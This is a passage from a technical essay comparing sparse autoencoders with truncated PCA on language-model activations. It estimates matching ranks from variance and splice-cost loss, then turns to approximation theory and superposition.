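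These SAEs are only four times as wide as the activation dimension and were trained on five million distinct activations, a hundredth of the number in SAEBench. Wider SAEs trained for longer would presumably do better, so the gap in the table probably understates what SAEs can achieve.

Delisle and Tan scored both methods in the table on the last 100,000 activations of the training set. This makes little difference for the SAEs. Their FVU on separate test text is 0.141 for GPT-2, the same as in the table, and the largest increase is in Qwen, from 0.316 to 0.330. PCA has far fewer parameters and was fitted on a million activations, so I don't expect a large change there either, but nobody seems to have published its held-out figures.

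### What others have published

The most likely sources do not report a matching rank for a language model's SAE. Karvonen and colleagues include a PCA baseline in every SAEBench chart, but they keep all the components, 2,304 of them for Gemma-2-2B. The baseline therefore reconstructs activations perfectly at an L0 of about $d$, which gives only the point at the far end of the curve. Keeping only the first $r$ components and varying $r$ would produce the whole curve, and the SAEs to compare it with already exist at six sparsities and three widths.

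*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential SAE paper, plots unexplained variance against the number of active latents for SAEs only. It uses PCA as a baseline when comparing how interpretable the directions are, and again in an editing experiment on Pythia-410M. In that experiment, the researchers changed a name in a sentence and copied coefficients from the altered sentence into the original until the model's predictions for the two sentences matched. This took fewer SAE latents than principal components. The result gives a kind of matching count, but for one narrow task rather than for reconstructing activations in general.

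Outside language models, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the first $k$ principal components with SAEs at the same $k$, as the table above does, using vectors that summarise satellite images.

Several papers report points on the PCA curve of a language model, usually with PC1 included. In GPT-2, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) finds that two of the 768 components hold 90% of the variance after block 3. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and $n$ if $n$ directions share it equally. At the final layer it is 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium, compared with 23 to 113 in Pythia and Qwen models. A ratio near 1 mostly reflects PC1's share and gives almost no information about how quickly the rest of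 the curve falls, which determines the matching rank.

### An estimate for Pythia-1.4B

Without a published curve, one can still estimate where it would go. Pythia-1.4B has 2,047 directions outside PC1. Suppose their eigenvalues follow a power law, with the $i$-th proportional to $i^{-0.75}$. The sum of $i^{-0.75}$ is 7.89 over the first 64 directions and 23.47 over all 2,047, so

$$\text{FVU}(64) = 1 - \frac{7.89}{23.47} = 0.664,$$

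which is close to the measured 0.660. To get down to the SAE's 0.229, PCA has to capture 77.1% of the total, or 18.09 out of 23.47. The running sum reaches 18.09 at about $i = 840$. On this estimate, 64 latents do the work of roughly 840 principal components.

This is an extrapolation from one measured point, and the power law is an assumption. The exact exponent matters little: 0.754 fits the measured value precisely and gives 832. The shape matters much more. Without assuming any shape, the measured point still sets limits, because each principal component captures no more variance than the one before it:

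- The first 64 components capture 34.0% of the variance, an average of 0.53% each. No later component can exceed that average, so reaching 77.1% takes at least 146 components.
- The other 1,983 components hold 66.0%, an average of 0.033% each. The earlier ones among them hold at least their proportional share, so PCA gets there by component 1,360 at the latest.

The results below use the same calculation for all nine models, with the exponent fitted exactly to each model's measured point. All ranks exclude PC1.

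| Model | Fitted exponent | Estimated matching rank | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.96 | 260 | 86–357 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.88 | 350 | 97–525 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 460 | 121–585 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.75 | 830 | 146–1,360 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 640 | 107–1,417 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 790 | 106–2,165 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.87 | 550 | 108–1,714 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.72 | 1,390 | 181–2,571 |
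| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 1,370 | 157–2,660 |

In every model, the lower limit is above 64, so PCA needs more components than the SAE has active latents, whatever the spectrum looks like. Hundreds of components is a reasonable guess for all nine models, but the data so far do not prove it.

One published figure for GPT-2 fits badly with the estimate. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that 256 components, including PC1, hold about 99.9% of the variance in blocks 3 to 8. If PC1 held 96.9%, as in Delisle and Tan's sample, the remaining 0.1% would be about 3% of the variance outside PC1. The power law predicts that 28% would remain at that rank. With only 3% remaining, the SAE's matching rank would be below 256, not 460. Both measurements could come from one spectrum only if it dropped sharply around component 256. More likely, the two papers sampled different tokens and layers, but the conflict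 is a good reason to compute the curve before quoting any of these ranks.

### Counting bits

Comparing 64 latents with 840 components ignores the bits needed to record which latents are active, which PCA does not need. For the SAE on Pythia-1.4B, there are about $2^{536}$ ways to choose 64 latents out of 8,192, so recording the choice takes about 536 bits. At 8 bits per coefficient, the 64 coefficients take another 512. The total of 1,048 bits could hold 131 PCA coefficients, so the fairer comparison is 840 to 131, or about six to one instead of thirteen to one. Even the most favourable spectrum for PCA requires 146 components, so the SAE keeps an advantage at this precision. At 4 bits per coefficient, the SAE's code would be equivalent to 198 components, and the advantage would depend on the estimate of 840 being roughly right. Both codes could be shorter in practice, for example by giving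 common latents short labels and minor components fewer bits. The SAE also needs a larger stored dictionary, because its decoder holds 16.8 million numbers, compared with 1.7 million for 840 principal components and 4.2 million for the complete PCA basis. The dictionary is stored only once, so its size matters little over billions of tokens but a great deal over a few thousand.

### How the matching rank changes with L0 and width

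Delisle and Tan varied the sparsity and width of their GPT-2 SAEs and trained each version from ten random starting points. The last column below applies the GPT-2 power law from the previous table to their median results.

| Width | $k$ | FVU outside PC1 | Estimated matching rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.183 | 390 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.149 | 440 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.113 | 510 |
| 1,536 | 64 | 0.176 | 400 |
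| 6,144 | 64 | 0.131 | 480 |

(The middle setting scores 0.149 here and 0.141 in the nine-model comparison because the training and the test text differ slightly.)

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increases the estimated rank by only about 30%, so the number of components each active latent replaces falls from about twelve at $k = 32$ to seven at $k = 64$ and four at $k = 128$. Choosing a very sparse SAE can therefore make the ratio look impressive, so a matching rank needs to be reported with its L0, and preferably with the ratio at several values of L0. The SAE's advantage should keep shrinking as L0 grows, because PCA's error reaches zero at rank $d$ and a trained SAE's error generally does not.

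Widening the SAE also raises the matching rank. Doubling the width from 3,072 to 6,144 latents lowered FVU by 12%, equivalent to adding nearly 40 components on the estimated curve. At $k = 64$, recording which latents are active takes about one more bit per active latent after a doubling, or 64 bits in all, enough to store eight PCA coefficients at 8 bits each. The gain in matching rank is therefore larger than the extra bits account for in this case. Gao and colleagues nonetheless warn that comparing errors across widths is not fair, because a wider SAE passes more information through the same number of active latents.

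Their own measurements suggest how far this could go. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fit the normalised error with a formula in the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

where $\beta_n = -0.017$ and $\gamma = -0.042$. In the first term, $n$ has the exponent $\beta_n + \gamma \ln k$, which is $-0.16$ at $k = 32$ and $-0.19$ at $k = 64$. Each doubling of the width therefore reduces that term by 11% or 12%, with slightly more benefit at higher $k$. The second term does not depend on width, so the matching rank should level off at some point as the SAE gets wider.

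### How it changes with layer and model

Both curves change from layer to layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) finds that later layers need fewer principal components for the same explained variance, which by itself would lower their matching rank. But a growing PC1, as in the early layers of Pythia-160M, can produce the same pattern with almost no effect on the matching rank. A useful comparison of layers therefore requires recomputing the PCA curve outside PC1 at each one.

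The SAE's unexplained variance does not rise or fall steadily with depth. Delisle and Tan scored Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma-2-9B. FVU outside PC1 was 0.180 at layer 9, 0.272 at layer 21 and 0.232 at layer 35, with an L0 between 49 and 58. If the PCA curve were the same at all three layers, the matching rank would be lowest at layer 21, but nobody has published the PCA curves needed to check this.

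A fixed number of components explains less of the variance in models with a larger dimension. In the Pythia family, 64 components leave 34% of the variance unexplained in the 70M model and 74% in the 6.9B model. The SAEs' unexplained variance also rises, from 12% to 28%, even though their width grows with the model. Gao and colleagues similarly found that, at $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error. The estimated matching rank rises from 260 to 1,390 across the four Pythia models but falls as a share of the available directions, from 50% to 34%.

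Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B both have 3,584 dimensions, but their estimated matching ranks are 550 and 790, so dimension is not the only influence. Much of that difference comes from the latents that Qwen's SAE uses for PC1. Removing PC1 before training lowers the SAE's FVU from 0.316 to 0.212 and nearly doubles its estimated matching rank, to about 1,070, although the model and its PCA curve are unchanged.

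## Measuring the effect on the language model's loss

The matching ranks so far are based on explained variance. Finding the matching rank for loss requires putting each reconstruction back into the language model and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get.

### The splice test

The test needs two runs over the same held-out text. The first leaves the model unchanged and gives its usual cross-entropy, $\text{CE}(x)$. The second replaces every token's activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction and gives $\text{CE}(\hat{x})$. Then

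$$\text{splice cost} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x).$$

For PCA, the replacement takes three lines, with `mu` and `U` from the PCA fit:

```
def splice_pca(x, r):        # x: activations at one layer
    z = (x - mu) @ U         # coefficients on all d components
    z[..., r+1:] = 0         # keep PC1 and the next r
    return mu + z @ U.T
```

For an SAE, the function returns the decoder's output plus anything the researcher took out before encoding, such as the mean or PC1.

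Some papers report perplexity, which is $e^{\text{CE}}$. A splice that raises CE by $c$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^c$, so an increase of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10% and 0.7 nats doubles it. When Cunningham and colleagues spliced reconstructions into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase in CE of $\ln(40/25) = 0.47$ nats.

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If a splice changes all the other probabilities but not that one, the loss stays the same, and if it raises that one, the loss falls. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, compares the original probabilities $p_i$ with the new ones $q_i$ over the whole vocabulary, and is zero only if they all agree. Gao and colleagues measure both, which seems sensible.

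### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many SAE papers convert the splice cost into a percentage. Karvonen and colleagues use the loss recovered score, as does *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(\hat{x})}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)},$$

where $\text{CE}(0)$ is the cross-entropy after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as zeroing scores 0%.

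Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, so even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison. Suppose it leaves the model guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens, which gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats. The Pythia-70M example starts at $\ln 25 = 3.2$ nats, so the denominator is 7.6, and a reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.47 nats scores 94%. One that tripled perplexity would raise the loss by 1.1 nats and still score 86%.

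Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 has the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Some work uses other denominators. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, from February 2026, divides the splice cost by $\text{CE}(x)$ and subtracts the result from 1. On that scale the Pythia-70M splice scores 85% rather than 94%. Reporting the splice cost in nats along with $\text{CE}(x)$ is simplest, because readers can calculate the rest from those two numbers.

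### PCA truncation in GPT-2

*Variance Is Not Importance*, by Samuel Salfati, measures GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 after projecting its activations onto the leading principal components. The last column shows the results converted to nats.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (unchanged model) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
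| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance triples the perplexity, and losing a hundredth multiplies it by eleven. These fractions are of a total that includes PC1, which explains part of the effect, but a comparison with SAEs will show that it can't explain all of it.

Salfati fitted PCA on only 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on only 16 held-out samples, far fewer than the 1,000 chunks Salfati recommends for evaluating a model before deployment. Salfati also works at fraQtl AI Research, a company that develops compression methods. Salfati argues for quantisation (storing every number at lower precision) over dropping directions, and a bad result for PCA supports that argument. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but someone else should repeat the experiment.

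The bigger problem is that Salfati labels the results "blocks 3-8" without stating whether each run projected the activations at one block or at all six. If it was all six, and the increases in loss added up, each block would account for an average of about 0.19 nats at 256 components and 0.40 at 64. The increases need not add up, because each projection changes the input to the next block. Salfati also doesn't state whether the projection subtracted the mean and restored it afterwards. If it didn't, some of the increase in loss may come from losing part of the mean.

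Replacing several layers can even change which method performs better. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on activations with a linearly predictable part removed. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the loss better when they replace several layers together. A PCA result from replacing six blocks would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of replacing one.

### Splice costs of SAEs

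Delisle and Tan measured how splicing in their TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ affected each language model's loss, replacing one middle layer at a time. They used one SAE training seed and 256 validation sequences per model, or about 18,000 predicted tokens. "PC1 separate" refers to the SAEs trained with PC1 removed. The last column repeats the standard SAEs' FVU for comparison.

| Model | Cross-entropy, unchanged model | Splice cost, standard SAE | Splice cost, PC1 separate | FVU outside PC1, standard SAE |
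|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.217 |
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.227 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.330 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.113 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.284 |

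Splicing in the standard SAEs raises perplexity by 8% (Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2) to 27% (Pythia-6.9B). FVU barely predicts which models have the largest increases. Pythia-70M has the lowest FVU of the nine models but the second-highest increase in loss, and the rank correlation between FVU and the increase in loss is only 0.15. An FVU of 0.2 in one model therefore can't be converted into nats of added loss using another model's results.

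Handling PC1 separately reduces the increase in loss in every model, by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 11% in the others. The smaller gains may not be reliable. In another experiment, with three seeds and 64 sequences, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 nats with either kind of SAE. Qwen's loss was still 0.043 nats lower when PC1 was handled separately.

The loss also depends on the layer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the loss with a standard SAE in place was 3.25 nats at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. The loss was over 0.4 nats higher at layer 23, the last layer, than at either of the others, even though PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance there.

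Extreme-norm tokens can dominate the increase in loss from splicing in an SAE, as well as the FVU. The GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained without such tokens reconstructs ordinary tokens slightly better than the standard SAE, but splicing it in gives a loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Almost all of that 1.2-nat difference must come from the roughly 1% of tokens excluded from its training. Anyone splicing in a released SAE should check whether its training excluded extreme-norm tokens and, if so, leave those tokens' activations unchanged for both the SAE and PCA.

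### Deleting PC1 or PC2

Delisle and Tan also tested components one at a time, replacing a component's coefficient with its mean on other text and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For PC1, they also tried the mean coefficient at the same token position. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy, with the average for five random directions as a control.

| Model | PC1 deleted | PC1 set to its mean at that position | PC2 deleted | Random direction deleted |
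|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.799 | 0.004 | 0.290 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.223 | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.545 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.411 | 0.303 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.010 | 0.000 | 0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.865 | 1.859 | −0.003 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.003 | −0.023 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.330 | 0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

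Deleting PC1 always increases the loss, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it ruins the model. But in GPT-2, Llama and the two Gemma models, replacing PC1's coefficient with its mean at that position works nearly as well as keeping the true value. In those models, PC1 seems to give later layers little information beyond a token's position, mainly whether it comes first. In Qwen and the Pythia models, massive activations also occur at later positions, and the mean is a worse substitute there.

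Deleting PC2 has a much less consistent effect. It raises GPT-2's loss by 0.29 nats, more than three times the increase from splicing in the whole SAE, although PC2 can hold at most about 3% of the variance. Deleting it makes no real difference in Qwen, and Gemma-2-9B predicts this text better without it. So adding a component to a PCA reconstruction can increase the loss, even though it can't reduce the variance explained. If the PCA loss curve crosses the SAE's loss more than once, the matching rank should be the point after which PCA's loss stays below the SAE's.

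### Putting the two studies side by side

With 64 latents, the SAE raises GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, while PCA with 256 components raises it by 1.13 nats. Taken at face value, these figures imply that PCA would match the SAE's loss at a rank between 256 and 768.

The variance figures show why this doesn't work. Salfati needs two components to reach 90% of the variance after block 3, so PC1 holds less than 90% and the rest hold more than 10%. If 256 components miss 0.1% of the total variance, they miss less than 1% of the variance outside PC1, while the SAE misses 14%. PCA would have to increase the loss 14 times as much as the SAE does, with a far smaller error. The later layers may be that sensitive to the last 512 components, but projecting at six blocks or mishandling the mean could also produce this result.

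The two studies differ in other ways. Salfati's samples are 256 tokens long and Delisle and Tan's at most 128, which affects PC1's share of the variance. (The unchanged models are at least similar: Delisle and Tan's cross-entropy of 3.958 corresponds to a perplexity of 52, against Salfati's 47.)

Delisle and Tan come close to comparing PCA and SAEs by their effect on the model's loss. They fit both at the same layer of nine models, but they report only variance for PCA and never splice its reconstructions into the model.

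### Why variance and loss diverge

Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the error on one token. If it is small, its effect on the loss is approximately

$$\text{CE}(x + \delta) - \text{CE}(x) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. *Your SAE looks solved* makes the argument with the first term alone. If errors point with the gradient about as often as against it, that term averages out over many tokens and the second one remains. (For KL divergence the first term is exactly zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$.)

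Suppose for simplicity that $H$ is the same for every token, with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $h_i$. The average cost is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top \delta)^2\big].$$

Splice cost sums the squared error in each direction, weighted by the model's sensitivity in that direction, $h_i$. The numerator of FVU is the same sum with every weight equal to 1.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 and a sensitivity of 0.02, and another has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. Rank-1 PCA keeps the first direction, which gives an FVU of only 10% but raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1 = 1$ nat. Keeping the second direction instead would give an FVU of 90% but raise the loss by only $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02 \times 9 = 0.09$ nats.

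PCA minimises the unweighted error exactly, and ordinary SAE training minimises it approximately, so neither method accounts for sensitivity. An SAE might still give a lower loss than PCA if its dictionary happened to include rare, low-variance directions to which the loss is sensitive. It might also give a higher loss, and the formula alone is not enough to determine which.

Salfati offers two measurements of sensitivity, and neither helps much. In the first, small random changes along each of GPT-2's 768 components had about the same average effect on predictions. Salfati concludes that importance, defined as variance times sensitivity, must be spread broadly over the components. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance is exactly as concentrated as variance, and dropping the low-variance components should be nearly harmless. The perplexities show that it is not. One possible reason is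 that the test changed activations by about 1% of their norm, which may not predict the effect of deleting hundreds of components.

The second measurement finds the 128 directions at block 15 of Mistral 7B that correlate best with the output of block 31. They overlap by only 4% with the first 128 principal components. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3% on average, if overlap means the shared fraction of the two subspaces. A small overlap is not very surprising, because the method ignores variance when it selects directions. The chosen directions predicted the output of block 31 with an $R^2$ only 23% higher than that of the principal components.

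Variance explained is a better guide to the loss among similar SAEs for the same model. Gao and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs at a fixed L0 and found that the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction follows a power law in the reconstruction error. This relationship does not hold when they change $k$ after training, and their TopK SAEs increase the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions at the same reconstruction error. Similarly, Delisle and Tan found that whitening GPT-2's activations before training lowered FVU outside PC1 from 0.137 to 0.134 but raised the loss by 0.022 nats. Since two kinds of SAE with similar reconstruction error can differ in their effect on the loss, we should expect at least as large a difference between an SAE and PCA.

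The amount of training also has a large effect on the loss. *Your SAE looks solved* compares SAEs with $k = 8$ in the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The SAE for Pythia-410M explains 96% of the variance and the one for Pythia-70M explains 81%, but splicing them in raises the loss by about 77% and 66%, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 50 million, the increase for Pythia-70M fell from 66% to 33%, while explained variance rose only from 81% to 86%. At $k = 32$, ten times more training reversed the order of the two models. The matching rank in loss could therefore be far too low for an undertrained SAE, even if its FVU seems acceptable.

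One could also train an SAE on the loss directly, as Cunningham and colleagues suggested in 2023. End-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after the splice. Comparing such an SAE with ordinary PCA would be unfair, because only the SAE is trained using the model's predictions. A fairer comparison would be with a rank-$r$ projection trained on the same KL divergence.

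### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

An SAE's error can do more harm than a random error of the same length. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called these errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically miss something the model uses.

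The random points may have been too easy a baseline. Gurnee's noise was isotropic, which means it was equally strong on average in all 768 directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most of the noise therefore falls in directions where activations hardly vary, and it may have little effect on the later layers.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried moving each activation $x$ towards a random one, $x'$, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The change $x' - x$ includes $-x$, so it partly erases the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoids this by using the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, as the direction of the error. These two activations come either from real text or from a normal distribution with matching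 covariance.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for isotropic noise on about two million tokens. With the new baselines, the difference between the effects of SAE errors and noise mostly disappeared. At layer 6, errors from SAEs across a range of L0 values had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched noise. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. SAE errors in GPT-2 thus seem about as harmful as typical differences between activations. This is less alarming than Gurnee's finding, but it is little evidence that SAEs preserve what matters most.

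It is hard to guess from these results whether PCA's errors or the SAE's do more harm at equal FVU. A truncated PCA makes all its errors in low-variance directions. Isotropic noise also falls mostly in such directions and does comparatively little harm, which suggests that PCA's errors may be mild for their length. However, PCA's errors are systematic, because PCA removes what the activation contained along the dropped components, and Lee and Heimersheim found that errors containing $-x$ do more harm than errors that don't. SAE errors are partly systematic too. About half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

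The effect of an error on the model's predictions can also depend on the SAE's sparsity. When Lee and Heimersheim rescaled the errors of ordinary SAEs to the same length, those from SAEs with a lower L0 changed the predictions more, so a result at $k = 32$ might not hold at $k = 128$.

### A direct comparison

The experiment that would answer the question is small. GPT-2 at layer 6 is a convenient place to start, because SAEs and a published splice cost already exist there. The comparison needs:

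- one layer at a time, with the same held-out tokens for both methods and the same rule for extreme-norm tokens;
- the mean and the exact PC1 coefficient restored in both reconstructions, using an SAE trained with PC1 removed;
- PCA splice costs at ranks from 0 to $d - 1$ after PC1, closely spaced where the curve approaches the SAE's cost;
- SAE splice costs at several values of $k$ and a stated width, with enough training that further training barely changes the loss;
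- KL divergence alongside cross-entropy;
- covariance-matched random errors, rescaled on each token to the length of the SAE's error.

Rank 0 keeps only the mean and PC1, which removes nearly everything specific to the token but preserves the model's attention sinks. It would therefore be a more informative baseline for loss recovered than zero ablation.

Both methods should run on the same documents, with uncertainty estimated by resampling whole documents. The relevant quantity is the difference $\text{CE}(\hat{x}_{\text{PCA}}) - \text{CE}(\hat{x}_{\text{SAE}})$, because much of the variation between easy and hard texts cancels. This helps when the reconstructions raise the loss by less than 0.1 nats and the loss itself is around 4.

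Reading across from each SAE to the PCA curve then gives the matching rank in loss, as it does in variance. The second comparison is at equal FVU and uses the measured matching rank in variance, which is probably around 460 for the GPT-2 SAE with $k = 64$. If PCA at that rank raises the loss as much as the SAE does when spliced in, the two matching ranks agree and the variance calculation, which takes less compute, is enough. If PCA raises the loss more, the variance comparison understates the SAE's advantage, because PCA needs still more components to match the loss. If PCA raises the loss less, some of the SAE's lead in variance comes from reconstructing parts of the activations that the later layers barely use.

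## Why a few directions chosen per token can match hundreds of fixed ones

The GPT-2 SAE with $k = 64$ explains as much variance as an estimated 460 principal components. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the directions separately for each token, which lowers the error on almost any data, including pure noise. Mathematicians explained this effect long before anyone trained an SAE.

### One subspace, or the best terms for each point

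Approximation theory studies how well a few simple terms can stand in for a complicated object. DeVore (1998), in *Nonlinear approximation*, compares two ways of choosing the terms from an orthonormal basis. Let $c_1, \dots, c_d$ be the coefficients of one centred activation in such a basis. Linear approximation keeps the first $n$ coefficients for every activation. On this token, its squared error is

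$$\sum_{i > n} c_i^2 .$$

With the principal components as the basis, this is rank-$n$ PCA. The alternative, $n$-term approximation, keeps the $n$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, whichever they are. If $c_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest, the squared error is

$$\sum_{j > n} c_{(j)}^2 .$$

Both sums contain $d - n$ squared coefficients. The second contains the smallest ones on that token, so it can never exceed the first.

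Choosing directions per token is called "nonlinear" approximation because the sum of two 64-term reconstructions may need 128 terms if they use different directions. In PCA, all rank-64 reconstructions (measured from the mean) lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace, so their sums do too.

Linear approximation works well if the coefficients shrink in the same order for every token. The accuracy of $n$-term approximation depends only on the sizes of the coefficients, whatever their order. DeVore gives the example of a single high-frequency wave. A linear method that adds frequencies from the lowest upwards has to include all the lower ones before it reaches the wave's frequency, while an $n$-term method needs only one term.

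An SAE selects from directions that overlap and may outnumber the dimensions. DeVore calls selection from such a redundant set highly nonlinear approximation, and in 1998 described its theory as fragmentary. Because the directions overlap, the $k$ with the largest dot products are not always the best $k$ to use, and finding the best $k$ among thousands can be impractically slow. An SAE's encoder instead uses learned weights to choose directions in one step, without guaranteeing that they are the best.

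### A thousand sparse directions

Suppose a space has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 orthogonal directions, each active on 2% of tokens, independently of the others. When a direction is active, its coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Otherwise it is zero.

Every coefficient then has mean zero and variance 0.02. Because the signs are independent, the coefficients of different directions are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is therefore 0.02 times the identity, so all 1,000 eigenvalues are equal and any orthogonal set of directions could serve as the principal components. Any $r$ of these components explain $r/1{,}000$ of the variance, so explaining 80% takes 800 components.

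A typical token has only about 20 active directions, so 20 coefficients rebuild it exactly. The number of active directions varies across tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A TopK reconstruction with $k = 20$ would therefore miss active directions on more than 40% of tokens and leave about 9% of the variance unexplained. With $k = 35$, it would miss any on fewer than one token in a thousand.

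An SAE would need 2,000 latents here, one for each sign of each direction, but its L0 would still be about 20.

PCA does badly here because it uses only the covariance matrix, which does not show how each coefficient's variance is spread over tokens. A coefficient that is $\pm 1$ on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.02, and so does one that is $\pm 0.14$ on every token. Choosing directions per token would not help in the second case, since all 1,000 coefficients would always be the same size.

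Real features presumably differ in frequency and strength. A direction that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$ has variance of about $p a^2$. A direction active on one token in 10,000 would therefore need to be about 14 times as strong as one active on 2% of tokens to have the same variance. As a result, PCA tends to drop rare features, even those that stand out clearly on the few tokens where they occur. An SAE can use a latent for such a feature on exactly those tokens, if its training data contained enough examples to learn the direction.

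### More features than dimensions

A language model may represent many more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly orthogonal, and the number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such a network computes $x = Wf$ from the features $f$ and recovers them as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three, much as PCA might. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two opposite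 pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The others are 144° apart and have a cosine of $-0.81$. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and $-0.81$ for the other two. Adding a bias of $-0.31$ and applying a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for feature 1.

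This fails if features 1 and 3 are active together. The dot product for each falls to 0.19, while feature 2, which is inactive but lies between them, gets 0.62, so only feature 2 remains after the bias and the ReLU. But if each feature is active independently 10% of the time, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs, and only half of the pairs cause this error. Such errors would be much more common if the features were dense.

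If all five features are equally common and strong, the pentagon data has the same variance in every direction of the plane, so PCA would return two arbitrary perpendicular directions.

In 768 dimensions there is much more room, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 0.036$. Suppose that 3,072 features have random directions and $s$ of them are active with strength 1. The dot product for an inactive feature is then a sum of $s$ small cosines of random sign, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s/768}$. For $s = 20$ this is 0.16, and about three of the 3,052 inactive features would have a dot product above 0.5. For $s = 64$ it is 0.29, and about 125 inactive features would exceed 0.5. Interference grows with the number of active features, and a simple threshold stops working well somewhere between these two cases. An encoder that allows for the overlaps can do better.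 Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem, gives conditions for recovering a sparse vector exactly from fewer measurements than it has entries.

One such condition appears in Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume that

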